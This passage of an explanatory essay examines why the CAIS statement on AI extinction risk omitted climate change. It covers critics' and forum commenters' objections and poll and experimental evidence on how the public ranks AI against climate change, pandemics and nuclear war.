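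Dan Hendrycks made his "yes/and" remark in a Twitter thread he posted with the Statement. According to TRPlane, he named systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization as important and urgent risks, and argued that societies can manage several risks at once. In the same thread, he called it reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them, a remark Popular Science also quoted. His list omits AI's energy use, so he answered the general objection but not Baker's version of it.

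The Center for AI Safety itself compares AI with climate change and nuclear war. It supports the comparison by arguing that present and future harms from AI are connected, because mass surveillance with AI could lead to a tyranny that nobody can remove.

Brauner and Chan go further and trace both kinds of harm to the same causes. Engineers don't know how to make AI systems work reliably as intended, and competition pushes organizations to use them without enough checks. Their example is the Dutch tax authority, which relied on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. The argument about shared causes applies only partly to AI's effect on the climate. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not its software works as intended, but companies competing to build larger models will tend to use more power. If governments monitored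 the use of large amounts of computing power, as Brauner and Chan propose, they would also learn something about where the electricity goes, though neither mentions that benefit.

The comparison with climate change and nuclear war shows that a society can work on two dangers at once, but attention to one may still reduce attention to the other. Ng pointed out that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI, so hours spent on extinction may leave fewer for risky products already on sale. This distraction objection seems right for AI policy, where the same few officials handle everything. It is less convincing for climate change, which has its own ministries, treaties and campaign groups. Researchers have since tested parts of the objection with surveys.

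### Complaints from people who shared the worry about AI

Some people who wanted the Statement to succeed also disliked the omission. One forum commenter accepted that climate change was unlikely to cause extinction but still called leaving it out probably the biggest problem with the text, because it made the sentence seem slightly right-wing, as if the signers were ignoring an obvious problem, and put readers on the defensive. Some people on the left already suspected that those who worried about AI did not care about climate change, and the Statement seemed to confirm it.

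The commenter proposed replacing "societal-scale risks" with "risks to our species or our civilization" and adding climate change to the two examples, which would have made the Statement seven words longer. The proposed phrase has an advantage, because it makes clear that the list includes dangers that might wreck civilization without killing everyone.

The discussion that followed included the familiar warning that naming climate change would annoy both left and right. The first commenter was impatient with people who think climate change is fake. Someone objected that political coalitions always include people with views one finds absurd, so anyone who insists on sound opinions will have few allies. The commenter replied that CAIS could not stay neutral, because readers would treat either naming climate change or omitting it as a signal. The commenter concluded that CAIS might as well side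 with the people who accept the evidence on warming, who would probably be more open to evidence about AI too.

There is little sign that readers saw the Statement as right-wing. Downes noticed that climate change was missing, as did Lazar and colleagues, but neither concluded that the Statement was right-wing. But someone who was merely put off might never have written about it, so the lack of such complaints doesn't prove much.

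The other complaint came from a commenter who was surprised not to see climate change because it was "the one major risk where we are doing a good job". On this view, governments neglect future pandemics and nuclear war, so a promise to take AI as seriously as those two is not very reassuring. Naming climate change would have set a higher standard.

Climate change probably does get the most effort of the three. According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, it receives more than ten times the investment that engineered pandemics do. The "good job" is more doubtful, because a great deal of effort can still be too little. McKibben signed the statement because he thought the world had ignored the warnings about climate change, and Lazar and colleagues believed that the catastrophe had already started.

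The nuclear precedent is a strange model for managing AI, although Hendrycks held it up as a success in the Center for AI Safety's press release. The organization writes on its own overview page that the world has narrowly avoided nuclear war more than a dozen times, and that on several occasions one person prevented it. In 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo while under attack from American depth charges, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to agree.

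But little work was being done on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety estimated that only about 2% of the papers at the leading machine learning conferences were relevant to safety. For a field that small, even matching the effort the world puts into preventing pandemics would have been a large increase.

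## How the public took the comparison

Critics and forum commenters were guessing how the public would react to the Statement. On June 2 and 3, 2023, a few days after the launch, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that often surveys opinion on AI, asked American adults about it. It recruited 2,503 of them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and used the answers of the 2,407 who passed its checks.

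Analysts of an online survey estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the Statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. People who take online surveys aren't a cross-section of the country, so the analysts modeled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then used the population's known make-up to predict how the whole country would have answered. Asking whether people supported the Statement, instead of whether they agreed with it, gave almost the same result. Adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree, though a majority of them agreed.

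Other pollsters later reused the exact wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did. The Harvard figure fits the age pattern, though Harvard students are unusual in many other ways.

Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement in its poll might still not support the policies needed to make AI as high a priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons. In the same poll, 68% of adults said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

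### The people who disagreed

Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked 1,101 new people recruited through Prolific whether they agreed with the Statement and had them explain their answers in writing. It then sorted the explanations from the 342 who disagreed by theme. An explanation could count under more than one theme.

The most common reason, given in 36% of the answers, was that other problems deserved priority. Climate change came up especially often, though the Statement doesn't mention it. "I think climate change is a closer problem," one person wrote. Another expected the changing environment to make us extinct "way way sooner" than AI could.

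The 36% is a share of the 342 people who disagreed with the Statement, because the researchers sorted only their answers. That is about 123 people, or 11% of everyone who took part. The number who named climate change must be smaller, but Rethink Priorities doesn't give it. Some people who agreed with the Statement may also have wanted climate change included, but nobody counted them. The researchers also didn't weight this sample to match the population, so its figures can't be combined with the 26% from the first poll.

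Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of people under 30, the group's median age, said other problems came first, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. If age had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. But the researchers had looked through various groups and themes without a prediction in mind, which makes a chance finding more likely, and they recommend checking the result in a larger sample. They proposed their explanation, that many of these answers named climate change or other progressive causes, only after seeing the numbers.

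A different comparison would not have persuaded many of the others who disagreed, since 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups thought people would always control AI, or mentioned its benefits.

### Three ways to read "alongside"

Many people objected to comparing AI with the two dangers the Statement names. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities suggests that readers may take the comparison to mean that AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class of risk, or only that it is one of the risks society has to manage. The researchers did not sort the answers by interpretation, so nobody knows how common each one is. Complaints about putting AI "on the same scale" as world crises suggest that a good number of those who disagreed took the comparison as a claim of equal importance.

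The effect of adding climate change would depend on how people read the statement. Someone who thinks climate change is the world's gravest problem would object more if they read the statement as a claim of equal importance, because it would then put AI on a par with climate change. If they read it as describing a portfolio of priorities, the addition would reassure them that AI wasn't meant to displace climate change. If they read it as defining a class of risks, the omission itself may offend them, because it suggests that climate change belongs in a lesser class.

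The follow-up can't show whether the omission reduced support for the Statement, because no one saw a version that named climate change. People who thought AI was less serious than nuclear war might have said the same about climate change. People's stated reasons are also weak evidence, because they may not know why they hold an opinion and may construct an explanation afterwards. Someone who finds the idea of dangerous AI silly may write that climate change is more urgent, but would still disagree with the Statement if it named climate change.

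An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four versions: the original sentence, one that adds climate change, one that replaces pandemics with climate change, or one that stops after "global priority". They would ask separately how much people agreed with the sentence and how concerned they were about AI, because a comparison can annoy readers without making them less worried. Detecting a change of five percentage points in agreement would take about 1,500 people per version. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects on Democrats and Republicans would take roughly four times as many.

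No one appears to have published a test of the Statement with climate change in it. Rethink Priorities proposed a similar test, comparing messages that mention other priorities alongside AI with messages that don't.

### Where people rank AI and climate change

Polls about the causes of extinction make it less surprising that climate change came up unprompted. In April 2023, weeks before the Statement, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the most likely cause. AI ranked last among the five specific threats listed. In the summer of 2024, it asked 1,452 British adults to name three things likely to end humanity within 100 years, without giving them a list. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *The Rapture* (2025), each a survey of about 1,100 Americans, let people pick up to three causes from a list.

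| Poll | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 (one choice) | 42% | Second place | 8% | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, summer 2024 (three answers, no list) | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 (up to three choices) | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% |
| YouGov, US, September 2025 (up to three choices) | 51% | 35% | 26% | 12% |

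(The British figure for nuclear war includes other weapons of mass destruction.)

In each of these polls, at least twice as many people chose climate change as AI. In both American polls from 2025, the three most popular answers were nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, in that order, so the Statement names the public's first and third choices but not the second. If the drafters simply wrote down the first disasters that came to mind, those differed a little from the public's top choices.

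Climate change is also by far the most partisan of the three. In the August 2025 poll, YouGov found that 56% of Democrats picked it, compared with 12% of Republicans. The gap was 16 points for pandemics and one point for nuclear war. These results somewhat support the argument that naming climate change would have strained a broad coalition. They also suggest that pandemics were a safer choice than one might expect after the quarrels over COVID-19. But YouGov polled ordinary citizens two years after the statement, while CAIS had collected signatures from scientists and executives.

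Rankings can understate worry about AI because they don't count a person who puts it fourth. When pollsters ask about one danger at a time, the gap between AI and climate change nearly disappears. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports that a quarter of Americans think climate change is likely to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives a figure of 27% for AI, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June 2026. The two surveys covered slightly different populations, so the comparison is rough. Only 6% of the registered voters in Jain's report named AI as one of their top two issues.

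The way pollsters ask also affects how often people cite AI. About 9% of the British respondents named it unprompted, while around 17% picked it from a list in earlier YouGov polling. Rethink Priorities suggests that the idea may not occur to people until somebody mentions it, or that they may have thought of it but worried about looking silly.

AI has probably moved up the list of public worries since then, though no single poll tracks the change. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A year later, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Just over a third put the development of AI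 among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

If the distraction objection is right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter, and in the third they rated all of these.

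The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall, and it stayed higher than concern about extinction. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

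This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't cover climate change. The harms in the reported results all come from AI, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi list "importance of other societal issues" among the 19 outcomes they measured across the experiments, but in the main text they don't report a result for it or specify which issues they asked about. It is still an open question whether a warning about AI makes people care less about climate change.

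The experiments also measured only how a few headlines affected individuals in one sitting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. The review contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms, including environmental ones, less visible.

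### Tests of the message

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public on AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Repeated choices like these show how strongly people prefer one message to another, which ordinary ratings often don't.

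Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mostly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The method only compares messages with each other, so the weakest theme might still persuade some people. None of the themes was climate change, and a message about weapons differs from a sentence that compares AI with nuclear war.

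The test is also a harsh standard for the Statement, because Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, whereas CAIS wanted experts to feel able to speak. The researchers themselves describe the Statement as the most successful attempt so far to win public and media attention for the risk of extinction from AI, and Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when it came out, though from a very low base.

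Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey has some bearing on the forum commenter's hunch that people who accept the evidence on warming would be more open to evidence about AI. It describes a group called World Guardians, equivalent to 31.2 million adults, who worry about climate change more than average and expect AI to make it worse. Of all the groups, they are the most likely to think there is too little regulation of AI. But the researchers singled them out partly because they were worried about AI, so the group isn't evidence that the two concerns generally go together. In the August 2025 YouGov poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI as a cause of extinction, although many Democrats may have used up their three choices on nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.
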